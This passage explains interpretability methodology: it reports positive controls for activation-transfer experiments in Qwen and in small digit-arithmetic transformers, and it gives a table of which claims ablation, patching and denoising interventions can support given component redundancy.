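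A negative result is informative only if the method can detect a transfer when one exists. In one positive control, Quirke added a known task direction to Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite, as prompts do in the main experiment.

Another positive control used small transformers trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly in the residual stream, and the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best control. The other two models didn't store the operation this way, so their results aren't evidence about the method's sensitivity. The successful case also doesn't show that the method would detect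 an operation carried by attention heads in a large model.

The full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence (necessity, readability, repair and transfer) do not always occur together, but does not conclude that these models lack a portable representation of the operation. Such a representation might be spread over several heads or lie in the MLPs. If so, moving one head would fail for the same reason that denoising one input to an AND gate fails.

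### Interventions, claims and redundancy

The table matches each intervention with the claim it can support. These claims hold only for the chosen dataset, metric and replacement value.

| Intervention | Claim supported | Redundancy withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate or noise one component | Necessary in the intact model | None; copies and backups can both hide the effect |
| Ablate one component with others frozen, as in path patching | Necessary once the frozen components can't react | Frozen backups, but not copies that are already enough |
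| Ablate a component and its suspected backups | Necessary as a set | Copies and backups inside the set |
| Project out a subspace at every later point | The model needs what the subspace carries | All components that write to it, but not copies in other subspaces |
| Denoise one component | Sufficient to shift the output within the full model | Parallel copies, but not components that counteract the patch |
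| Ablate everything outside a circuit | Sufficient as an isolated circuit | Outside copies and backups can't help, but the test doesn't detect them |
| Remove the same heads from circuit and model | The circuit includes the redundant parts | Only redundancy that the tested sets expose |
| Move an output to another prompt, with matched controls | The component carries content that works in a new context | Parallel copies that agree with the patch, but not content spread over several components |
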